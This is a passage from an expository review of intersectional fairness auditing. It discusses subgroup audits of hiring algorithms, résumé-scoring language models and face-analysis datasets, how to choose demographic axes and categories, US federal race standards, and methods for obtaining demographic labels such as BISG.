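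Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The study breaks the audit down by job but keeps the usual broad racial groups and doesn't combine race with gender. It therefore supports finer audits in general but doesn't provide evidence on whether to split "Asian" or look at Black women separately.

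Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues pooled the data and got the same result. They then tested each position separately and counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
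|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, pooled | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions tested | 877 | 748 | 883 | 772 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 1.9% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 17.6% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the positions flagged. For Hispanic applicants, it cut the number of flagged positions from 46 to 6, so an auditor who skipped it would have reported a problem that the data barely support. For Black applicants, it cut the number from 136 to 82, so more than one position in ten still fails, even though the vendor's pooled figures look fine.

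Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, about 26% of all the applications they made. Asian applicants sent another 115,317 applications to positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants. These counts measure exposure rather than harm, because the models recommended many of these applicants anyway. To measure the harm, the researchers estimated that if each affected position had recommended Black or Asian applicants at the same rate as its most selected group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more, or 40,833 in total.

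Grouping positions by occupation instead of pooling them all still hid most of the problem. In computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 15 of the 48 positions failed before correction and 8 after it. Only architecture and engineering had combined ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, but these figures cover only eight and ten positions, respectively.

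The right unit to audit may depend on the purpose. The vendor had 555 models for its 1,746 positions, and 42 of those models served more than one company. An auditor should look at the position to learn whether an employer's hiring for a job is fair, but might do better at finding faulty software by grouping the positions that share a model, which would also give larger samples.

The main weakness of the study is missing data. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They think their figures understate the total adverse impact, since they couldn't count affected people who gave no race or positions they couldn't test. The totals probably are too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

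Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they could compare selection rates but not true positive rates. They didn't see the employers' final decisions, and adverse impact alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Games may also produce different gaps from résumé screening. Still, pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model it built, and the results suggest that trying to remove bias and getting a reassuring pooled figure are poor substitutes for checking each job once real people have applied.

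### Language models that score résumés

A researcher testing a language model can avoid the problem of missing labels by inventing the applicants. Usually, the researcher gives the model the same résumé under different names and checks whether its answer changes. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women of the same race the same surnames. Nobody has to disclose their race or gender, and researchers can make every subgroup as large as their budget allows. But such tests can only cover groups that a name or some other cue can signal, and they measure the model's response to that cue, not the model's effect on real applicants.

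*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises a large test of this kind by An, Huang and colleagues. They created about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications and names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Five language models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in points above or below the score of a white man with the same qualifications. The averages assume equal numbers in each subgroup.

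| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| White | 0 | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Average | −0.15 | +0.30 | |

Black men scored 0.30 points below white men, while Black women scored 0.16 points above white women. An audit by race alone would find a gap of only 0.07 points because these opposite effects nearly cancel, much as they did in the hypothetical screening programs.

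A badly chosen broad group would have been even more misleading. The preprint *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) compared everyone who was Black or female with white men, and the combined group scored higher. From that comparison alone, Black men would appear to benefit from a model that in fact scored them lower.

The gaps are small for any one applicant. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely than white men to advance, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Black men's impact ratio would be roughly 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men below white men. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests have given conflicting results about who is at a disadvantage.

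In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to answer yes or no to giving an applicant a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, 9 favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and the other 4 showed no significant gap. Two of the 9 results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models.

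The results for gender are harder to reconcile with those of An and colleagues. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while An and colleagues found that it scored women higher. The tests may have used different versions of the model, and in one the model gave a score while in the other it made a decision. An audit of one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

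Gao and colleagues also crossed race with gender in their profiles, but they report the two gaps separately. Most of the later models favoured women as well as Black names. An average advantage for Black names could therefore come entirely from Black women, while Black men did the same as white men or worse. The existing data are enough to check this without new labels.

Black men had a much larger disadvantage in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested models that search résumés for the best matches to a job. They were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of the cases tested. An audit by race alone would also have found bias, since the models preferred white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%, according to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. The finer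 comparison mainly showed that Black men were the most disadvantaged.

### When the finer comparison added little

Some tests that crossed race with gender showed little that an audit of race or gender alone would have missed. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white. Five language models estimated a salary for each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert.

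Every model gave the male versions higher average pay estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%, and this was true within each of the six groups. The racial gaps were less consistent. An audit of gender alone would have found the pay gap and its correct direction for every race.

The gap reflects more than gender, however, because the researchers also gave the male versions stereotypically masculine descriptions, such as "decisive", and the female versions feminine ones, such as "empathetic". They repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models then gave the male version a higher estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one did when acting as the senior expert.

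Keita and colleagues also asked four models to identify the group each résumé was meant to represent. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but Native American versions only 48% of the time and white versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The study's comparison of "white" and "Black" résumés may therefore be closer to a comparison of unmarked and Black ones.

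*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) came closer to a null result, with no statistically significant sign that the effect of race depended on gender. Six models played job-seekers of different races and genders and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When an advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, the models gave their lowest ratings as Black job-seekers, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Women's and men's ratings differed by at most 0.16 points within any racial group. The tests for an interaction between race and gender gave p-values of 0.62 and 0.21, compared with the usual threshold of 0.05.

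An audit by race alone would have described this pattern well. But each combination of race and gender had only 120 ratings, pooled across the six models, so the test could have missed a small interaction between the two. An and colleagues needed a far larger experiment to measure gaps of less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The test also measured how models respond to advertisements, which may have little to do with how they judge applicants.

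### Faces, from Gender Shades to FHIBE

In Gender Shades (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They grouped the faces by skin type and gender together and found that the programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Those programs are now long out of date, but much of the later work still follows the study's design.

Two years later, a competition showed that systems with excellent overall scores could still have this kind of problem. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest, which tested face verification, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Of the 36 active teams, 10 achieved an AUC above 0.999 and very low scores on the contest's measures of bias. Yet the ten best entries had higher false positive rates for dark-skinned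 women, meaning they were more likely to mistake two different women for the same person. They also had lower false negative rates for these women, so a measure combining both kinds of error could have made the difference look smaller.

Later researchers divided faces much more finely. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) used the FairFace image collection, whose labels for seven races, nine age bands and two genders make 126 groups. Its training set has 86,744 images, an average of nearly 700 per group. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applied the same kind of testing to language models that can read images, asking them how likely it was that two face images showed the same person. Running part of one benchmark took about 20 days of computing on a high-end chip for each model.

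Most image collections used in fairness research were built without the consent of the people pictured, and annotators guessed those people's race and gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative from Sony AI called FHIBE. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who all agreed to this use and stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry. Combining these with six skin types gives 1,234 groups, but half of them have nine images or fewer.

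Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or matching two faces. The largest gaps appeared between groups defined by several traits at once, which is unsurprising with so many tiny groups. In a more convincing analysis, they included only groups of at least ten people and kept only differences that passed a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

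Broad trends remained after this filtering. Younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the groups that models handled best. People over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst. But the trends were a poor guide to any one program, as two face detectors show:

| Face detector | Best-served group | Worst-served group |
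|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | she/her, skin type I, Asian ancestry | he/him, skin type II, African ancestry |
| MTCNN | she/her, skin type II, African ancestry | he/him, skin type IV, European ancestry |

Skin type I is the lightest on this scale and type VI the darkest. RetinaFace did worst on a group of African ancestry, but a developer who therefore checked only such groups in MTCNN would have missed the group on which MTCNN did worst. The finding supports testing many subgroups for each system, rather than only one that an earlier system failed.

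FHIBE also has labels for traits such as hairstyle, pose and how much of the body is visible, which sometimes explained a gap better than demographic labels did. RetinaFace found fewer faces of people with he/him pronouns partly because it was worse at detecting bald people. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people largely because of grey or white facial hair. Face-matching models were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, which Xiang and colleagues traced to greater variation in their hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, without having to collect more pictures of women.

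Models that detect people in pictures were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, another image collection. One of the models, Faster R-CNN, did better when more of the body was in view. When the researchers used the extra labels to select only images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone. Skin tone may still have an effect, because a difference is harder to detect in a smaller set of images. But splitting people into more skin tones would probably not have revealed that much of the difference came from partly hidden bodies.

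## Deciding which axes and categories are enough

Tests of person detection on FHIBE showed that extra labels help an auditor only if they are the right ones. Nobody can collect every label, so someone has to decide in advance which axes to include and how finely to split each one.

Wang and colleagues leave that judgement to a domain expert's understanding of "intersectional power dynamics", the ways a society combines advantages and disadvantages such as those of race and sex. They follow the example of Crenshaw, who needed only two races and two sexes to show how the courts were failing Black women. This test helps auditors focus on people with a history of unfair treatment rather than on arbitrary divisions. But Wang and colleagues don't explain how to settle disagreements between experts.

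### Other tests for a sufficient list

The simplest alternative is to use the attributes that the law protects. This gives an auditor a short, defensible list of attributes that a company usually has to consider anyway. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, objects that legal protection can lag behind discrimination. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly new, so an auditor who followed the law a generation ago would have left out people who already faced discrimination. An auditor can therefore treat the protected attributes as a minimum, with others added as needed.

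An auditor can also look for plausible reasons why the system could fail some people more than others. If the developers of a speech recogniser used few recordings of Scottish speakers, for example, accent belongs on the list of axes. This test keeps the list short, but people often discover the reason only after they find the gap. Few auditors would have guessed that grey facial hair causes trouble for models that divide a face into parts.

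People who use a system or are subject to it can point out categories that nobody has recorded. Kong retells an account of airport body scanners by Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary. The operator has to select "male" or "female", and the software compares the passenger's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock's body departs from both norms, so either choice sets off an alarm. An audit of false alarms among men and women would not reveal this problem, even if it also divided them by race and age, because the data have no category for nonbinary people.

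However, such accounts depend on people noticing the harm. A traveller knows when a scanner raises an alarm, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the software shortlisted others with similar qualifications.

The most direct test is to split a category and see whether the results differ, as Movva and colleagues did in Boston. But an auditor needs the finer labels to run this test, so it does little to help them decide which labels to collect. A small sample may also show no difference where a larger one would.

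It makes sense to combine these tests. The law can determine the minimum set of categories, and mechanisms and personal accounts can add to it. Measurement can then show which categories are safe to merge, if the sample was large enough to reveal a difference that mattered.

### From a system to a list of axes

Suppose a US hospital wants to use a speech recogniser to transcribe patients' calls to a nurse. A mistake in a drug name could lead to bad advice, so the hospital plans to compare how often the software gets words wrong for different groups of callers.

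The hospital starts with US rules against discrimination in health care, which cover race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Next, the auditor looks for anything that changes how people speak, because the software receives only sound. Finally, the hospital reads complaints and talks to patients who gave up on the phone line, some of whom stutter and found that the software cut them off.

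A healthcare case suggests that language deserves its own axis. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a team whose model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language materials about the infection. It would have had much more trouble finding this without a field for spoken language.

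The hospital's first list might look like this:

| Axis | Main reason for including it | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Accent or dialect | Changes the sounds the software receives | 6 |
| First language | Affects pronunciation and choice of words | 4 |
| Speech disability | Complaints from patients, and the law | 3 |
| Age | Voices change with age, and the law | 3 |
| Gender | Pitch, and the law | 3 |
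| Race and ethnicity | The law, and dialects that the first axis misses | 7 |

Skin tone isn't on the list because it can't affect a sound recording. Religion isn't on it either, though the hospital could add it if callers reported a problem. For a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions, the auditor would add skin tone and the lesion's location on the body, and drop accent and speech disability.

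Even this short list makes 4,536 subgroups, so a trial of 9,000 calls would average about two calls per subgroup. The hospital could report each axis separately and then add the combinations it has a specific reason to suspect. It might look at older people with speech disabilities, because strokes can affect speech and become more common with age. It might also compare Black women and Black men who speak the same dialect. If callers from Mexico and Cuba had similar error rates over many calls, it could merge the two groups.

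### The stopping problem

The hospital's numbers are typical. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from a modest list for Europe. It has three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is non-white, plus three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592

They think this may be an underestimate, since there are more ethnic groups and nationalities than the list includes, and it leaves out age. Adding five age bands would raise the total to 12,960. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) get more than a thousand subgroups from ordinary survey questions on religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation, and note that it is unclear when to stop dividing groups.

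In principle, an auditor could keep dividing groups until each contained one person. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have more possible combinations of answers than there are people on Earth. But as Himmelreich and colleagues point out, a classifier's accuracy for a group of one is either 0 or 1. Equal accuracy for every group would then require the system to be right about everyone or wrong about everyone.

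Kong sees a dilemma in deciding how finely to divide groups. If auditors keep splitting, they end up comparing individuals and lose sight of racism and sexism, the reason for the audit. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups count, and that choice may be as arbitrary as checking race and gender separately.

Kong illustrates how hard the choice can be with an imagined hiring program trained on a company's past employees. Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities did well at the company, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not, so the program favors the first group. An auditor would have to decide whether the second group needs protection, as Asian women do, or whether the difference is a coincidence.

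### Can auditors justify stopping?

One answer is to consider only groups that are large enough to measure. Kearns and colleagues build this into their measure, which multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this weighting sets a lower standard for small groups. If the limit is 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population will always pass, because even a gap of 100 percentage points gives a score below 0.01.

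The measure can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's score is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 2%, with both accuracies unchanged, the score doubles to 0.014 and the same model fails.

Kong adds that a group may be small in the data because of the discrimination it faces. Before 1970, the GM plant in St. Louis employed one Black woman, so a minimum group size would have excluded the people the company wasn't hiring. Small numbers limit what an auditor can measure, even with statistical methods, but they are no reason to assume a group is treated fairly. It would be more accurate to list the group as untested.

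Another answer is that an audit's purpose limits which groups it needs. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that dividing groups infinitely is a serious problem "only in the abstract". An auditor who wants to show that a supposedly fair model discriminates may need only one axis, while an auditor checking whether the model breaks the law needs the legally protected attributes.

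Auditing a chosen set of groups works well for proving that a system is unfair, since one badly treated group is enough. It helps less when a company wants to show that its system is fair, because the system could treat a group the auditor left out badly. The company can truthfully claim only that the auditor found no problem among the groups checked.

Wu and colleagues similarly recommend a "narrowly tailored" definition of fairness for each problem, with a public explanation and a historical justification. Publishing the reasons would let outsiders challenge the list of groups. But they also think the definition should reflect the incentives and power of whoever creates the algorithm, which could let a company choose groups for which it expects good results.

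In Kong's example of Asian men with West Coast degrees, it would help to check whether the disadvantage recurs elsewhere. A quirk in one company's records does limited harm if other employers don't share it. Disadvantages of race, gender and disability tend to recur across employers and in other parts of life, so they add up for the same people. That is a good reason to put those axes first. Quirks can still matter, because if many employers buy the same software, an arbitrary disadvantage can affect the same people in one application after another.

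These arguments support an order of priority, though not an exact number of subgroups. Groups that the law protects or that have a history of unfair treatment come first, followed by groups for which there is a plausible mechanism or a credible complaint.

### Why finer labels are not always best for training

Choosing categories for an audit is different from choosing them to train a model. Wang and colleagues showed this with 2018 census survey data from California and two prediction tasks, one about income and the other about whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes.

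The researchers trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms on the same people with three sets of group labels. The first set put all Asian and Pacific Islander people in one group. The second separated Asians from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The third had more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The researchers evaluated every model on the third set, regardless of which labels it had trained on, and measured the largest difference in true positive rate between any two groups. They calculated this rate by averaging the probabilities a model gave to actual positives, which avoids choosing a cut-off.

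Training on the finest labels didn't always produce the smallest gap. For travel time, the smallest gap (0.03 ± 0.01) came from Kearns and colleagues' algorithm trained with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest this could be because a model fits noise in the data when groups are small, or because some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one.

The experiment shows that a developer can't assume the finest labels are best and should try several sets. It covered only two tasks in one state, so it can't show how often coarser labels will work better.

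To compare those sets, though, the developer needs to use the same fine-grained evaluation for each. If Wang and colleagues had judged each model by its own training labels, the model with a single Asian and Pacific Islander group would have had a gap of zero whether or not it worked for Hmong people, because there would have been no second group to compare.

They expect finer training labels to help more often with one kind of method, algorithms that adjust a finished model's decisions by learning just one or two numbers per group, such as a cut-off score. Because they learn so little about each group, these algorithms are less likely to fit noise.

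### The same distinction can matter for one task and not another

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn about Black women from data on other people. They trained the neural network on one subgroup at a time, using the same number of people from each, and measured its AUC for Black women. The table shows AUC as a percentage, with margins of error of one or two points.

| Prediction task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
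|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, the group a model was trained on made little difference. For travel time, a model trained on white men was much worse at ranking Black women than one trained on Black women. For health coverage, the differences were small, and the one between Black women and Black men was within the margin of error.

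The researchers then trained models on the best mixture of data from Black men and white women they could find. For health coverage, adding data from Black women barely improved the results for them. For travel time it helped more, which suggests that Black women's data contained a pattern absent from the other two groups, though the results were noisy.

All of these data came from the same state and year. A developer who tested only the income model might have concluded that the distinction between Black women and everyone else didn't matter, which would have been wrong for travel time. This is a reason to reconsider the list of axes for each new use of a system, even when the people are the same.

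### "Other" and people of several races

Any fixed list of categories leaves some people out, and many forms put them under "Other". The people in this group may have a lot in common. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race in the 2000 US census also identified as Hispanic, which the form asked about in a separate question. In those data, an auditor who dropped "Other" would have dropped a large group of Hispanic people.

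Wang and colleagues tried three ways of handling "Other" during training: keeping it as a separate group, moving each person in it to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving the group out. Keeping it separate was often best for predicting employment. For predicting income, no approach was best for every algorithm, and moving people worked better than keeping the group separate for two algorithms.

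Reassigning people to a different category is riskier in an audit. It replaces their own description of themselves with a guess, and it can hide the failure the auditor is looking for. Wang and colleagues warn particularly against using software to assign nonbinary people to a gender they don't belong to.

People of several races present a different problem, because they may belong to more than one group on the list. In her 2025 paper, Wang observes that multiracial people may fit with another racial category or stand alone, whereas nonbinary people should not merge with another gender. A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter:

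| People | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black only | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Black and Asian | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| White and Asian | 80 | 4 | 5% |

If the auditor creates a single "multiracial" group, its error rate is 10 out of 100, the same as for people who are only Black, which hides the problem. If the auditor counts everyone who is Black, alone or in combination, the rate is 16 out of 120, or 13%. The 30% error rate appears only in the specific combination, which has just 20 people. Counting people in every group they belong to avoids dropping anyone, but the groups overlap, so averaging their rates by group size generally no longer gives the overall rate.

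### Results for one axis are a poor guide to another

Wang's 2025 paper gives reasons to doubt that a system that treats races equally can be trusted to treat disabled people equally too. It argues that researchers need an explicit reason to apply a method designed for one axis to another, although some methods, such as comparing wages, may transfer well.

One of Wang's examples is a widely used test of stereotypes in language models. Its creators began with statements such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" and substituted every other group on their list. One result was "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is close to the opposite of a common stereotype, so a model's response to it reveals little about how the model stereotypes Asian people.

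The causes of unfairness differ too. Many American neighbourhoods are segregated by race but not by gender, so checking whether a lending model relies on postcodes could uncover indirect racial discrimination but would probably miss discrimination against women. Labels also go out of date in different ways. An auditor can update someone's age with arithmetic, but can't tell whether their gender has changed since they filled in a form.

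Wang's argument is mostly about methods and rests on examples, so it can't show how often results for different axes disagree. Still, it implies that passing a fairness test for race and gender is weak evidence of fairness on an untested axis.

### How companies choose in practice

Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policies. One product manager found it very hard to choose the most relevant groups because "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to decide. A researcher expanding an organisation's list of categories worried that it could grow to 20 or even 100. Someone in healthcare feared that a patient in a very narrow category would become "an N of 1" whom nobody knew how to help.

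Some teams asked clients and users for written feedback to find out which groups their systems were failing. Others relied on the law, but this caused conflict when practitioners thought a different group mattered more. One researcher described showing colleagues that a product failed for one group, but the policy team asked why anyone was testing for it. A substantial minority of interviewees had shelved work on such categories.

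Convenience also played a large part. Nearly all the companies that collected their own data had data on gender and age, but few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race. One manager said the company put gender first because gender was something it could act on. A list of axes chosen this way only reflects which labels were available, but an outsider might take it for a considered judgement about which groups matter.

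Some interviewees worried that their lists were too American. Even a familiar word can mean something different elsewhere. Vethman (2025) notes that people of Surinamese descent in the Netherlands may identify as *Bruin* (Brown) as well as *Zwart* (Black), depending on the context. A Dutch auditor who copied an American form would miss that distinction.

These interviews are several years old, and about 80% of the participants worked in the United States. They can't show how common each problem is, but they suggest that asking for "a domain expert's understanding" won't achieve much unless the company gives that expert the power to choose.

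### Official lists and their future

Many American organisations avoid the choice by copying the government's categories. These come from a standard set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The standard is meant to make data on race and ethnicity comparable across the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

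The current version, which OMB (2024) published to replace its 1997 standard, has a single question with seven main categories:

- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian
- Black or African American
- Hispanic or Latino
- Middle Eastern or North African
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- White

People can choose as many as apply. Agencies must normally collect more detail, so Asian people can also choose options on the form such as Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, or write in others, such as Hmong. This level of detail is much closer to what a fine-grained audit needs than the five groups in the EEOC's 1978 guidelines.

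The Middle Eastern or North African category is new because the 1997 standard counted these people as White. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026, Pew Research Center) estimates that the group numbered between 3.1 million and 5.2 million in 2024, depending on how one uses ancestry, race and other factors to define it. Two auditors could both report results for "Middle Eastern" people but describe quite different populations.

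FHIBE, Sony AI's image collection, divides people differently because it has a different purpose. It records ancestry instead of race, pronouns instead of sex, and six skin types, which matter for photographs but aren't in the federal standard. Its broad ancestry labels, such as African, Asian and European, suit an international collection better than American racial categories would. But a label based on continents would separate Egyptians from Lebanese people, whom the US standard groups together. An auditor who needs to cover disability will need another source, because neither list includes it.

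The federal standard is still in force but is taking effect slowly. OMB (2025) confirmed in September that the new provisions still applied, but postponed two deadlines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to update their data collection, six months later than before. The deadline for their plans has moved twice and is now 28 March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports a further setback at the bureau.

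The standard sets out how agencies should ask about race, but a separate rule proposed in September 2026 would prohibit the census from asking at all, according to KFF's *Proposed Changes to Demographic Data Collection in the Census* (2026). In November, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) described the rule as still a proposal. It said the same of a plan to end the EEOC's collection of race and sex data from employers, which covers about 50 million workers.

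If the census did not use the seven categories, auditors could still use them, but they would lose an important source of the population figures they need to check whether their own data leave out part of a group.

### What a grid of attributes leaves out

Some critics, including Hanna and colleagues, object to treating race as a fixed personal attribute, whichever categories are used. Race also depends on institutions and on how people treat one another, and even records from the same jurisdiction can list different races for the same person.

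For an auditor, this means "race" can refer to several things. If a face-matching program makes more mistakes on darker skin, skin tone may be the relevant measure. If human reviewers see a candidate's photograph, the race they perceive may matter more than the one the candidate would write on a form. For a lending model, the history of the applicant's neighbourhood may be important. Dividing any one of these measures into finer categories won't make it a substitute for the others.

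*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) describes a related dilemma. Using racial categories helps preserve an unequal system of classification, but ignoring them hides the inequality. The paper proposes using software to find segregated groups in data on where people live and whom they know, then using those groups in fairness work without naming any race.

Hanna and colleagues share the concern but reject the solution. They argue that racial categories are social inventions, but people still face discrimination because of them, and replacing the categories doesn't address that discrimination. Groups based on housing segregation may make little sense in a study of courts or jobs. People would also probably interpret the new groups as races, much as customers of DNA-testing companies do with genetic ancestry. These are good reasons not to replace racial labels,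 but an auditor could use the new groups alongside them.

Kong mainly objects that a grid of attributes reduces intersectionality to dividing people into smaller groups, when the idea was originally about how racism, sexism and other kinds of oppression work together. Dividing faces by race and gender can show that a program does worst on Black women, but not why the training images included so few of them. The reasons may include who collects the images, who designs the software and whom technology companies hire. Mirsch (2025) shares this concern and proposes ten requirements for designing, assessing and deploying systems with those wider inequalities in mind.

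The criticism is fair if a company responds to an audit by adjusting the numbers and looking no further. But a grid can also lead to the kind of investigation Kong wants. In the sepsis case, a label for spoken language led staff to discover that Spanish-language materials were missing. This was a failure of the healthcare provider, and changing the model would not have fixed it. Neither Kong nor Hanna and colleagues want researchers to stop using categories.

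Kong also questions whether equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy department, in a field that has very few Black women. If the department admits a third of each group, it takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman. An audit by race and gender would find no gap in admission rates, yet the department would remain overwhelmingly white and male. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting Black women at a higher rate. Others would call that unfair to the white applicants, and using finer groups wouldn't settle the disagreement.

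## Getting demographic labels and judging their quality

After choosing the demographic axes, an auditor must determine which category each person belongs to. The auditor can ask people directly (self-identification), have annotators judge from a photograph or recording, or use software to infer the category from names, addresses or images. Each method measures something different, so the same person can get three different labels.

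| | Self-identification | Annotation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Identity | Appearance to an annotator | The usual category of people with a similar name, address or face |
| Who goes missing | People who don't answer | People with no photograph or recording | People with rare names or unknown addresses |
| How fine it can be | As fine as the form | As fine as annotators can perceive | As fine as the data behind the method |
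| Typical error | Over-representing people willing to answer | Contradicting people's own answers | Putting minorities in the majority group |

### Asking people and looking at them

Researchers usually judge other demographic labels against self-identification, which can cover traits that observers can't see, such as a hearing impairment. However, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* that people don't always report the same race over time.

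European data protection law gives extra protection to data on race, but not to data on age or gender. Few of the practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought this ruled out collecting racial data entirely, but many said that companies generally avoided it because of the risk. Companies were also nervous about inferring race, partly because they might have to show customers the guesses.

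Annotation makes the most sense when the suspected harm depends on how people look to others. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which compares how often guests of different perceived races get their bookings accepted. If nobody involved in a decision sees the person or a photograph, an annotator's impression is a poor substitute for asking the person directly.

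Annotators can label people only by how they look, so they are unlikely to separate Korean from Chinese faces reliably. An auditor can have several annotators label each image and report how often they disagree. If they often disagree about a category, the auditor has a good reason not to publish a separate result for it.

Adding photographs to names may also do little to improve predictions of race. Dasanaike (2026) used data on American local officials in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*. An earlier team had predicted the officials' race from names and photographs with 88.8% accuracy. The language model Gemini 3 Flash reached 90.4% on a sample of 1,000 officials using only their names and cities. The difference could be due to chance, but the model did at least roughly as well without photographs.

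### Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally stops them from recording it, except for mortgages. Regulators have therefore inferred borrowers' race, most prominently in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) recount in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust those shares for where the person lives:

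probability of a race, given surname and place = (share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race who live in the place) ÷ the sum of the same product for every race

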